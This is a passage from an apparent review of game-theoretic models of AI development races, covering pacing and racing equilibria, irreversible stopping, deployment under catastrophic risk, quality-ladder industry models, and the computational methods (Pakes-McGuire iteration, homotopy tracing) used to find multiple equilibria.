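In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard, faster safety progress and more patient firms can each widen the range in which pacing is an MPE and narrow the range in which racing is one, and none does the reverse. In the RAND game of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, no level of danger rules out mutual acceleration as an equilibrium. This is because a cautious country in that game cannot reduce the danger once its rival accelerates, whereas a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce it at least until the rival catches up.

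Faster safety progress helps because it lets firms that pace grow faster, so they give up less by not racing. How much it helps depends on the shape of the hazard. Suppose the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold and remains at that level. The effective hazard is then 0.9 whatever g is, while both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, of the two equilibria, only racing exists when g is below 0.1, both exist when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing exists when g is above 0.55. Fast enough safety progress removes the racing equilibrium for any constant hazard above zero.

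Suppose instead that the hazard starts at zero and rises by κ for every unit of distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress still lowers the cutoffs, but it also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. As g approaches 1, the effective hazard approaches κ(1 − g)/(r − α + β). It shrinks in the same proportion as the cutoffs, so 1 − g drops out of the comparison. At g = 1/2, with the other numbers as before, both equilibria exist when κ is between about 2.9 and 7.5. As g approaches 1, this range falls toward a limit of 2 to 4. If κ is 3.5, the racing equilibrium survives as long as safety advances more slowly than a firm at full speed.

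Whether better safety research will end the race by itself therefore depends on whether danger jumps at the threshold or builds up gradually beyond it. That seems very hard to measure in advance.

The discount rate affects the cutoffs only if the hazard grows with distance. In that case, the worst dangers of a race lie in the future, and more patient firms give them more weight.

### Does a longer memory help?

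In a subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE), firms can also use a grim trigger, in which both pace until either one races, and then both race forever. Such threats don't make pacing possible at lower levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is an SPE outcome only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level the firms would pass through. With the profit function above, this condition gives the lower cutoff again.

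This is because a firm can always secure the racing payoff by itself, so no threat or equilibrium can leave it with less. For a wide class of profit functions, the grim trigger does sustain pacing whenever this condition holds, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. This cap makes the threat credible because it ensures that racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

Memory can still lead to outcomes that don't appear in any simple pair of Markov profiles. Suppose the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and r plus the hazard is less than α, so a firm's discounted profit grows while it races, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. Then there is an SPE in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, under the threat of a permanent race if either breaks the pattern. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they risk a disaster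 that pacing would avoid. So even if firms settle on an equilibrium they both prefer, it may not be the safe one.

With so many possible equilibria, a result that holds in all of them is more useful than a detailed description of one. In one of two such results, Fudenberg and Koh prove that both firms race permanently in every SPE starting from a tie at the threshold if h is below the lower cutoff and r + h is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). The second condition is hard to meet. In the worked case, r + h would have to exceed 5, but it is at most 3.5 when h is below the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 0.3, permanent pacing is impossible, but the theorem does not rule out equilibria in which the firms sometimes hold back.

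The other result is an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date. Each firm can guarantee itself a payoff of R. It may be able to guarantee itself more by pausing and relying on its rival's interest in avoiding disaster. If so, the rival can count on that higher payoff when it considers pausing at an earlier point, and repeating the argument raises the minimum payoff for both firms. This rules out equilibria with too much danger too early, because they could not give both firms that minimum. The proof requires r to be greater than α and g to be greater than 1/2, so it does not cover the worked case, where g is exactly 1/2.

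### Hidden progress

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. In a variant of the game, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes public, earns profits and creates danger only after a fixed lag L. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unnoticed for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts.

When h is between the two cutoffs and the hazard is always below (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only up to some maximum lag. With the worked case's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas give a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum falls to 0.09 because cheating is less dangerous to the cheater. When h is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag without a threat, because a firm whose rival always paces prefers to pace too.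 When h is below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot be an equilibrium even at a very short lag.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an embedded outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems. That commitment would remove one obstacle to pacing, but racing would still be an equilibrium. In the variant with a lag, where they look for Nash equilibria rather than Markov perfect equilibria, joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard.

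Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about public information does not apply directly here, because the teams in their race choose only once. When firms choose repeatedly, information also lets a firm respond to its rival's next move.

### When stopping is final

The number of equilibria depends heavily on whether a firm can resume after stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from two months earlier, analyses firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. Its model has no rising safety threshold, and the danger comes from advancing the frontier, not from having an advanced technology, so it ends when the last firm stops.

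If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every subgame perfect equilibrium the frontier goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It goes no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival had just stopped too. There can be several equilibria within these limits.

With the profit function exp(αA_i − βA_j) and a steadily rising hazard, the two limits coincide, and in every subgame perfect equilibrium the frontier stops exactly where the hazard reaches α. The final frontier is therefore unique, whereas the same profit function allowed both permanent safety and certain disaster in the September paper.

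The difference comes from what the rival can infer from a stop. Once the hazard has reached α, a firm whose rival has stopped for good wants to stop as well. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping first, and both know it. A reversible pause cannot be relied on to end the race, because the rival may expect the pausing firm to resume soon, in which case its best response is to keep racing. An irreversible commitment is therefore more useful for ending the race than a promise to slow down, although few companies would want to commit first.

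This result also depends on immediate detection and on trust. If firms are very slow to detect a rival's stop, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With fast but imperfect detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer to stop second, after seeing proof that the other has stopped. Under an additional condition on payoffs, the expected overshoot of the upper limit is at most proportional to the average detection delay.

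Fudenberg and Koh study trust in a setting where two rational firms would both like to stop immediately, but either firm's rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If it is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, better monitoring can do harm, because faster detection reduces the loss from waiting for confirmation before stopping. If both firms wait, the equilibrium with immediate stopping disappears. It returns when detection is faster still.

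### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose "cancellation effect" the previous section described, players cannot stop for good. Their only irreversible act is to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. AGI is worth V, is safe with probability π and costs I to deploy, and each player loses D in a catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race, the leader therefore gets πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower gets −(1 − π)D.

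Suppose that π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 20, but it has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 120. Between these values is the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss. At V = 60, for example, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50. Doubling D raises the upper end of the region to 220 but leaves the lower end at 20, so a bigger catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

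Overconfidence makes matters worse. A player who thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5 will prefer leading to following at any positive V, because it sees deployment as a way to prevent the rival's more dangerous attempt. The paper calls the gain from preventing that attempt the "saviour premium".

All these comparisons are between leading and following. If neither player deployed at V = 60, each would get 0, which is better than −30. So if the players decide only once, there is a second equilibrium in which both wait. In a continuing game, waiting would also have to remain stable despite each player's temptation to deploy later, when V has grown. Checking this requires calculating the value of waiting, which the paper leaves to future research. Its thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, assuming that the race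 is already under way and the rival will keep racing. The suicide region follows if a player expects its rival to deploy, but the model does not establish that players must expect this.

The suicide-region paper and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore differ on whether fear can help. In the suicide-region paper, a limited disaster that served as a warning would not slow the race, because the size of the danger does not affect who deploys when. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a warning that led both firms to raise their estimates of the hazard could make pacing an equilibrium, or even stop racing from being one. The suicide-region paper instead proposes changing the payoffs. In the example above, deployment would wait until V reached the socially optimal value if the loser received about 45 percent of the prize, or if the deployer faced an additional liability of 200, twice the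 cost of a catastrophe to one player. The paper acknowledges that nobody could post collateral for twice the cost of global ruin.

### States that deploy or wait

Players can also stop without committing themselves. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state's knowledge has three levels and rises at random. At the first level, a state can deploy only the most powerful version it can build. At the second, it can also choose a weaker, safer version. Deploying at either of these levels may win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the game continues. At the third level, a state can deploy without risk. Losing to the rival is less bad than a disaster, by an amount that depends on the enmity between the states.

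Stafford and colleagues consider only symmetric MPEs without random choices. When there are several, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, and they disclose this choice. They also computed the riskiest equilibrium and found the largest gaps between the two when the incentives to cut corners were moderate. In that range, each state is willing to hold back only if it expects the other to do so. The same is true in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, though the two models have little else in common.

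Choosing the safest equilibrium affects how to interpret their most surprising result, that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If deploying their most powerful versions immediately carries a risk of less than about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for both states to do so. Above 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20 percent, there is one in which the leader waits too. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore removes the equilibria in which a state waits, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

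But this applies to the best available equilibrium. The reckless equilibrium may also exist at 21 percent, and if the states were already playing it, the same improvement would make them safer. Whether safety research backfires would then depend on how the states were behaving beforehand.

Because these strategies are Markov, neither side can enforce a bargain by basing its actions on whether the other has kept it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study such a bargain in a related model. Two states do research towards a transformative AI without knowing how far away it is. Each discovery brings some benefit, research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states, and the leading state can share knowledge with the other. If strategies ignore the past, there are up to three kinds of outcome: a perpetual race, a race that the laggard abandons if it falls too far behind,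 or no research at all.

If rivals remember past moves, they can also form a pact. The laggard gives up research, and the leader passes on one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they return to one of the outcomes without a pact. The arrangement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states that renounced nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology.

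A pact in which the leader shares with the laggard in return for restraint may require a gap between them that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, only a gap of two discoveries sustains the pact. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, since it has a good chance of overtaking, and at a gap of three or more the leader would rather stop sharing. Higher stakes can help, because a leader with more to lose is willing to keep sharing in return for the laggard's restraint. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per period, no gap sustained the pact.

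Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard out of the race when paying it would fail. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer has a reason to pay. Expecting this, the laggard may refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to re-enter the race stays credible. In some cases the pact survives even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's research, because secret research is costly and an accident would reveal it.

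Considering only Markov strategies makes a dynamic game much easier to solve, but there is no general rule for how much cooperation this leaves out. A modeller who did so in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would still learn when permanent pacing is possible, but would miss the pact completely in the knowledge-sharing model.

### Two firms and a fixed rate of safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh's September results apply to two firms that have the same profit function, agree about the hazard, and care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses a disaster would cause to society. Disagreement about the hazard could also matter, since a firm that believes h is 0.4 will not pace even if its rival is sure that h is 0.9.

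In the model, firms have no control over safety progress, so a leader that pauses cannot shorten the wait by moving its researchers from capabilities to safety. In reality, the largest AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. Letting firms choose g could make a pause more attractive, but it could also tempt each firm to leave the safety work to the other.

A third firm would complicate the leader's decision to wait, because the leader would have to consider how its two pursuers would behave towards it and each other once they caught up. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, but it depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop.

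The number of firms is also fixed. A firm always earns some profit, however far it falls behind, so it never has a reason to leave. New firms cannot enter while the incumbents hold the frontier back, even though the incumbents' profits keep growing. Under the rules of the pacing profile, a newcomer that started behind would race to catch up.

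## How does a quality-ladder model describe competition among firms?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress costs a firm nothing, never fails and never wears off. Economists who study ordinary industries usually make the opposite assumptions. Their standard framework comes from *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (Ericson and Pakes, 1995). In it, a few firms invest each period to improve their positions, the results depend partly on luck, and firms can enter or leave. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) treats most applied dynamic games in the field as special cases of this framework.

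In every period, each firm makes decisions that affect only its current profit, such as what price to charge, and investment decisions that cost money now and may improve its position later. The state records every firm's position, and the modeller looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE).

In the quality ladder, a well-known version of this framework, a firm's position is the quality of its product. Pakes and McGuire (1992), in *Computing Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria*, illustrated their method for solving such models by comparing regulatory arrangements at one set of parameter values. Kryukov (2008), in *Dynamic Games in Industrial Organization*, describes a simple version with 18 quality levels and two firms that never leave the market. The numbers below are for that version.

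### One period on the ladder

The firms begin by setting prices. Each customer weighs quality, price and personal taste, and either buys from one of the firms or takes an outside alternative. Each rung up to the twelfth adds 1 to what a customer will pay, but the six rungs above that add less than 0.7 in total. Each pair of qualities has exactly one Nash equilibrium in prices, and prices don't affect future quality, so a modeller can calculate the profits for all 324 pairs of rungs once and treat them as fixed.

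A lead is very profitable. Two firms that are both on rung 12 earn about 5 each per period. If one of them is on rung 5 instead, it earns 0.26 and the leader earns 21.3, more than twice what the two equal firms earn together.

Each firm next chooses an amount x to invest. The investment succeeds with probability αx/(1 + αx), and success raises the firm's quality by one rung. Here α measures how effective investment is, and β is the discount factor. Both symbols had different meanings in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With α = 3, an investment of 1 succeeds 75 percent of the time and an investment of 2 succeeds 86 percent of the time.

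Finally, the outside alternative improves with probability δ. Customers judge the firms' products against it, so both firms then slip one rung. A firm whose investment succeeds in the same period ends up where it started.

Suppose that δ is 0.7 and that two firms on the same rung each succeed 70 percent of the time. On average, each firm stays where it is. There is a 15 percent chance that both rise, a 6 percent chance that both fall and a 37 percent chance that neither moves. In the remaining 42 percent of cases, only one firm succeeds, which opens a gap of one rung. The shock can change the gap only at the ends of the ladder, because it hits both firms equally.

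### How much to invest

Let V(ω₁, ω₂) be the value of a firm on rung ω₁ whose rival is on rung ω₂, meaning its expected profits from now on, minus its investments, with later amounts discounted. Let W1 be the firm's expected value next period if its investment succeeds, and W0 its expected value if the investment fails. The firm's problem is then

V(ω₁, ω₂) = max over x ≥ 0 of { π(ω₁, ω₂) − x + β[ αx/(1 + αx) · W1 + 1/(1 + αx) · W0 ] },

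where π is the profit from this period's sales. An equation of this kind, which defines today's value in terms of tomorrow's, is called a Bellman equation.

The firm should keep investing until one more unit of money adds exactly one unit to its expected discounted value. An extra unit adds βα(W1 − W0)/(1 + αx)², and setting this equal to 1 gives the investment rule

x = max{0, [−1 + √(βα(W1 − W0))]/α}.

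The firm's investment depends on W1 and W0 only through the gain from success, W1 − W0. If success would make the firm worse off, it invests nothing. With α = 3 and β = 0.925, a gain of 4 makes the square root √(3 × 0.925 × 4), or about 3.33, so the firm invests (3.33 − 1)/3, or about 0.78.

| Gain from success, W1 − W0 | Investment | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 40% |
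| 4 | 0.78 | 70% |
| 8 | 1.24 | 79% |
| 16 | 1.89 | 85% |

Once the gain is large, doubling it changes the odds of success only a little. Near the threshold of 1/(βα), or about 0.36, a small change in the gain can decide whether the firm invests at all. This can stop investment across a whole industry. When Kryukov starts both firms on the bottom rung with α = 3, they invest if δ is below about 0.74, but above that they invest nothing and stay on the bottom rung forever. A forecast for this industry is therefore fragile to parameter changes when δ is near 0.74, even if there is only one equilibrium on each side of that value.

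### What a firm expects of its rival

The gain from success depends on the rival. If q is the probability that the rival's investment succeeds this period, then away from the ends of the ladder

W1 = (1 − δ)[qV(ω₁+1, ω₂+1) + (1 − q)V(ω₁+1, ω₂)] + δ[qV(ω₁, ω₂) + (1 − q)V(ω₁, ω₂−1)].

The formula for W0 is the same except that the firm's own rung is one lower in every term. The rival's current investment determines q, and its investments in every state the two firms might later reach affect the values V. A lead is worth much more if the rival will stop investing once it is behind than if it will keep investing to catch up. A firm therefore can't decide how much to invest on rung 6 without some expectation of what its rival would do on rung 12.

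In an equilibrium, all these expectations have to be correct at once. Kryukov looks only for symmetric equilibria, but still has to find 324 values and 324 investment levels, each of which depends on others.

Several sets of expectations may be correct for the same parameters, even within a single state and with the value of every future state held fixed. Suppose that success is worth only 0.3 to a firm if its rival fails, but 4 if its rival succeeds, because being left behind would be costly. The expected gain from success is then 0.3 + 3.7q, where q is the rival's chance of success. If neither firm invests, the gain is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so neither starts. If each firm succeeds 63 percent of the time, the gain is 2.63, and under the investment rule each firm invests 0.57, which gives exactly that chance of success. As in a stag hunt, each firm wants to do what it expects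 the other to do. In a third solution, each firm succeeds about 2 percent of the time.

Expectations about the future can have the same effect. Kryukov describes a related model in which firms' costs fall as they make sales and rise as they forget what they learned. Given the value of each future state, the firms' current prices are uniquely determined. But if the industry gains know-how about as fast as it loses it, two different futures are possible, depending on what firms expect. Firms that expect one of them to dominate cut prices to make sure they become that firm, and the price war produces a dominant firm. If they expect to coexist instead, they have no reason to cut prices, so they do coexist.

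Doraszelski and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Foundations of Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, found two symmetric equilibria in a model in which two firms invest in production capacity. The chance of success has the same form as in the quality-ladder model, but each firm's capacity wears out independently. When both firms are at the fifth of ten capacity levels, each invests 1.90 in the first equilibrium and 1.03 in the second, for success rates of 82 and 71 percent. When one firm is at the lowest level and the other at the sixth, the smaller firm invests 2.24 in the first equilibrium and 3.92 in the second. So in the equilibrium where equal firms invest more, a firm that is far behind invests less.

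Doraszelski and Satterthwaite consider the two equilibria qualitatively similar. They see this as a problem because data on real firms would be unlikely to show which equilibrium the firms were playing. For other purposes the similarity is reassuring, since many conclusions will hold in both.

Some models have only one equilibrium. Aguirregabiria and colleagues give one set of sufficient conditions: the game ends at a known date, the firms are identical, and only one firm can invest in each period. Dropping any one of these conditions can allow several equilibria.

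Kryukov gives another set of conditions under which a game with a finite number of states has only one equilibrium. Firms can only move in one direction, and each state has a single equilibrium once future values are fixed. For example, on a ladder where firms never slip down, two firms on the top rung stay there forever, so the value of that state is the value of its profits. A modeller can use that value to solve the states one rung below, and so on down to the bottom. Capability never falls in Fudenberg and Koh's model either, but there is no top rung, so there is no last state from which to work backwards.

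Kryukov warns that the quality ladder may have several equilibria even when δ is 0 and firms never slip. One-way movement removes uncertainty about the future, but firms may still have more than one way to match each other's investments within a state, as in the example with gains of 0.3 and 4. Kryukov searched for multiple equilibria on the ladder without entry and exit and found none, but noted that some may exist. Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov later found multiple equilibria in *A Dynamic Quality Ladder Model with Entry and Exit*, where firms can enter and leave.

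### Patent races and laggards who give up

An older group of models treats innovation as a patent race, in which firms spend on research until one of them wins a single prize. *Technology Ladders and R&D in Dynamic Cournot Markets* (Ludkovski and Sircar, 2015) reviews this work, from races with one step to races with several stages, in which one firm can be ahead of another. The usual result in races with several stages is "increasing dominance", meaning that the firm closest to the prize spends the most because it is the most likely to win it. In versions without luck, the starting positions determine the outcome.

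Models in the Ericson-Pakes framework often produce a similar pattern. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite describe industries in which firms invest heavily while they are level, until one pulls ahead and the others "give up". On the quality ladder, a laggard stops investing when its gain from success falls below the threshold. It still sells its product, but it drops a rung every time the outside alternative improves.

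In a patent race, the firm that comes second gets nothing, so a firm that is far enough behind has little reason to continue. A laggard on the quality ladder earns something in every period and can catch up if the leader has a run of bad luck, so whether it gives up depends on the parameters. In Ludkovski and Sircar's own model, firms compete in a continuing market and each innovation permanently lowers the innovator's costs. Leaders tend to invest more in this model too, but a firm whose costs are too high for it to sell anything may still invest, because it could one day have the market to itself.

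Many AI race models have a prize for arriving first and so resemble patent races. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the ladder because profits continue until a disaster. Laggards in AI race models can also speed up by taking less care, which they can't do in a patent race or on the standard ladder. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind may race while the frontrunner pauses. A result from industrial economics about laggards giving up doesn't automatically apply to AI, since a laggard that wouldn't benefit from spending more may still benefit from being reckless. To study that choice on a ladder, a modeller would have to add accidents and a decision about safety.

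### How the Pakes-McGuire algorithm finds an equilibrium

Nobody can solve the quality-ladder model by hand, so economists use a computer. Pakes and McGuire's algorithm became the main tool for models of this kind. It starts with a guess at the firm's value and investment in every state. In each state, it takes the guessed values and the rival's guessed investment as given, and calculates the firm's best investment and the resulting value. After going through all the states, it replaces the old guess with the new numbers and repeats the process. It stops when another round changes almost nothing. Each firm's investment is then very nearly a best response to its rival's in every state, so the program has found an MPE.

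The program returns one equilibrium without showing whether others exist. Users can run it again from different starting guesses, but even if every run ends at the same equilibrium, there may be others. In 1994 Pakes and McGuire wrote that "nonuniqueness does not seem to be a problem" in this setting, and Kryukov reports that others often took the same view.

The example with gains of 0.3 and 4 shows why this check can fail. If the program first guesses that each firm succeeds 3 percent of the time, the best response is an investment that succeeds 6 percent of the time. The best response to that succeeds 18 percent of the time, the next 39 percent, and the numbers settle at 63 percent. If the first guess is 2 percent, the numbers fall to 1.8 percent, 1.1 percent and then zero. The third solution, at about 2.04 percent, lies between those two guesses, but each round moves the program further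 from it. More starting guesses would only produce the other two solutions more often.

Kryukov proves that the algorithm also misses equilibria in the model of learning and forgetting. When there are several equilibria, some of those between two that the algorithm can find are unstable under it, so it will miss them however many guesses the modeller tries. Moving only part of the way towards the new numbers in each round, a common adjustment, doesn't help. Kryukov also found unstable equilibria that the theorem does not cover.

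An equilibrium that is unstable under the algorithm needn't be unstable when firms actually play the game, because the algorithm's rounds are only steps in a calculation. One could justify selecting the stable equilibria by saying that real firms would probably move away from the unstable ones too, but one would then need to argue that firms adjust in roughly the way the algorithm does.

Reruns can also miss equilibria that a very similar program would find. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite found their first equilibrium with a version of the algorithm that replaces all the numbers at the end of each round, and their second with a version that uses each new number as soon as it is available. Many researchers had searched for multiple equilibria by varying the starting guess within one version, and Doraszelski and Satterthwaite warn that this can lead to the false conclusion that there is only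 one.

Even this limited search takes a lot of computation in larger models. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that a quality ladder with ten firms and twenty levels has more than 10 trillion states, so the values would be hard to store, let alone calculate many times over. With two firms, a more systematic search, homotopy tracing, is practical. It follows a path of equilibria as a parameter such as δ changes, and it can find equilibria that the Pakes-McGuire algorithm cannot reach.

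## How does homotopy tracing find equilibria that other methods miss?

Homotopy tracing starts from a known equilibrium at one value of a parameter, then changes the parameter and the equilibrium together in small steps, tracing a curve of equilibria. If the curve bends back on itself, the method follows it around the bend and finds several equilibria at the same parameter value. *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method* (Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2010) explains the method for economists.

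### Following the curve round a bend

The modeller first writes the conditions for an equilibrium as a system of equations,

H(x, λ) = 0,

where x is the list of unknowns and λ is the parameter that varies, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the 18-level quality ladder, x contains the 324 values and 324 investments, so H consists of 648 equations. The tracing begins where the game is easy to solve. If investment on the ladder has no effect, for instance, the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

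Kryukov and his co-authors illustrate the method with a single equation in one unknown:

−15.289 − λ/(1 + λ⁴) + 67.5x − 96.923x² + 46.154x³ = 0.

At λ = 0 its only real solution is x = 0.5. At λ = 0.3 it has three, namely 0.610, 0.707 and 0.783.

The obvious way to look for equilibria is to raise λ a little at a time and solve for x, starting each search from the last solution. This works until λ is about 0.314, where x reaches 0.65. Just beyond that point there is no solution nearby, so the search ends up near 0.80, on a different part of the curve. Lowering λ from 1 runs into the same problem at λ = 0.290, where the solution drops from 0.75 to about 0.60. Neither search would find a solution between 0.65 and 0.75.

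Homotopy tracing avoids this by letting λ go down as well as up. It treats both x and λ as functions of s, the distance travelled along the curve, which mathematicians call arc length. Staying on the curve means keeping H at zero as s increases, so the rates of change x′ and λ′ must satisfy

(∂H/∂x) x′ + (∂H/∂λ) λ′ = 0.

One solution is x′ = −∂H/∂λ and λ′ = ∂H/∂x. Multiplying both by the same positive number changes the speed of travel but not the direction.

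| Point on the curve | λ | x | λ′ | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Lower stretch | 0.300 | 0.610 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| First fold | 0.314 | 0.650 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Middle stretch | 0.300 | 0.707 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Second fold | 0.290 | 0.750 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Upper stretch | 0.300 | 0.783 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| End | 1 | 0.878 | 4.1 | −0.5 |

A fold is a point where the path reverses direction in λ. At each fold λ′ is zero but x′ is not, so the path continues. Between the folds λ′ is negative, so λ decreases as the path passes through the solutions that both simpler searches missed.

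A computer has to follow the curve in separate steps, each with two parts. The predictor moves a short distance in the direction given by x′ and λ′, which lands slightly off the curve wherever the curve bends. The corrector then returns to the curve using Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with straight-line approximations and solves those. For example, in a step of length 0.05 from the first fold, the predictor keeps λ at 0.314 and raises x from 0.65 to 0.70. The corrector then returns to the curve at about λ = 0.303 and x = 0.696. This point is on the middle stretch, and λ has begun to fall.

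### Regularity and smoothness

The derivatives of H form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row for each of the N equations and one column for each of the N unknowns and λ. Apart from its sign, each variable's rate of change along the path is the determinant of this matrix with that variable's column removed. If all these determinants are zero at some point, every rate of change is zero and the program cannot continue. The method therefore requires the Jacobian to have rank N everywhere on the path, a condition called regularity.

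An ordinary fold meets this condition. At a fold, the columns for the unknowns are not enough to determine the next step, but they are enough together with the column for λ. In the one-variable example, ∂H/∂x is zero at both folds, but ∂H/∂λ is not.

If H is regular and smooth, its solutions form only smooth curves. A curve can cross from λ = 0 to λ = 1, return to the side it started from, close into a loop, or run off to infinity. It cannot split or end partway between λ = 0 and λ = 1. These conditions also rule out isolated equilibria and continuous ranges of equilibria at a single λ.

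Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race fails this test when capabilities are public, because it can have a continuous range of equilibria. A program that approached this race by tracing equilibria of Emery and colleagues' version as the role of luck shrank to zero would reach only the safest equilibrium and would not show that others exist.

Modellers can rarely prove regularity in advance. Kryukov could not prove it for the model of learning and forgetting, so he checked that the Jacobian had full rank at every point the program computed. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009) prove in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* that almost all such games have a finite number of Markov perfect equilibria, each isolated from the rest. A path through many parameter values can still reach one of the exceptions.

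A more practical problem is that the differential equations used to trace the path require H to be twice continuously differentiable. The quality ladder model does not meet this requirement because investment cannot be negative. With the numbers used earlier (α = 3 and β = 0.925), a firm invests nothing until its gain from success reaches 0.36, and its investment rises with the gain after that. The path therefore has a kink wherever a firm starts or stops investing in some state.

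Kryukov and his co-authors remove the kink with a device from a 1981 textbook by Zangwill and Garcia. They replace investment with a new unknown z, which can be positive or negative:

investment = max{0, −z}^k and shortfall = max{0, z}^k.

The shortfall measures how far the first unit of investment is from paying for itself, and equals 1 − (βα × the gain from success). Investment and the shortfall cannot both be above zero. With k = 2, a gain of 0.2 gives z = 0.67, a gain of 0.36 gives z = 0, and a gain of 4 gives z = −0.88, so z passes smoothly through zero as the firm begins to invest. Setting k = 2 makes the equations once continuously differentiable, which was enough for the quality ladder, and k = 3 makes them twice continuously differentiable.

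The new variable adds curvature to the path, which slows the program. On the 18-level ladder, one trace took about 7,600 steps. Fewer than a hundred covered the part of the path where firms invest in every state, and the rest covered parts where investment in some state was starting or stopping.

### Tracing the Safe/Unsafe race

Fernández Domingos and Han's race, in its two-strategy form, is small enough to trace by hand. Let x be the probability that each firm plays Safe, and let the parameter be p, the chance that an Unsafe firm loses everything. With the payoffs given earlier, a firm that plays Safe earns more than one that plays Unsafe by

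G = 59x + 5.4(1 − x) − (1 − p)[121.6x + 68(1 − x)] = 53.6px + 68p − 62.6.

The firms are in equilibrium in three cases: both are Unsafe (x = 0) and G is zero or negative, both are Safe (x = 1) and G is zero or positive, or both randomise and G is zero.

At p = 0, G is −62.6 whatever the rival does, so the path starts at x = 0. It stays there as p rises, until mutual unsafety stops being an equilibrium at p = 0.921. The path turns back and follows the line on which G is zero:

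x = [68(1 − p) − 5.4]/(53.6p).

| p | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x on the backward stretch | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The path reaches x = 1 at p = 0.515, then turns forward again and runs along x = 1 to the end. It crosses p = 0.7 three times, at equilibria where x equals 0, 0.40 and 1.

Repeatedly calculating best responses would find only the first and last of these equilibria, since any expectation slightly above or below 0.40 leads both firms to one of those two. Kryukov proved that the Pakes-McGuire algorithm also misses equilibria on stretches of this kind. On a path traced from no forgetting to certain forgetting in the learning model, the algorithm cannot compute any equilibrium at which the forgetting rate is falling.

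The equilibrium on the backward stretch matters even though firms would probably not stay in it, because it gives the confidence a firm needs that its rival will choose Safe before it should do the same. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.55, that confidence rises from 3 to 85 percent. Mutual safety becomes more precarious but its payoff stays the same, so a modeller who computed only the two stable equilibria would miss the change.

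Both turns on this path are corners. The path is level as it reaches p = 0.921, then x rises by about 1.4 for each unit that p falls. The path has no single direction at the corner, so the differential equations don't determine where it goes next. Kryukov and his co-authors compare the program to a train, which can follow a curve in the track but derails if the track turns suddenly.

The cause is the same as on the quality ladder, since a probability, like an investment, cannot fall below zero. The same device therefore works. Let x = z² when z is negative, and let x = 0 and G = −z² when z is positive. The path near the first corner becomes

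p = (62.6 − z²)/68 for z ≥ 0, and p = 62.6/(68 + 53.6z²) for z ≤ 0.

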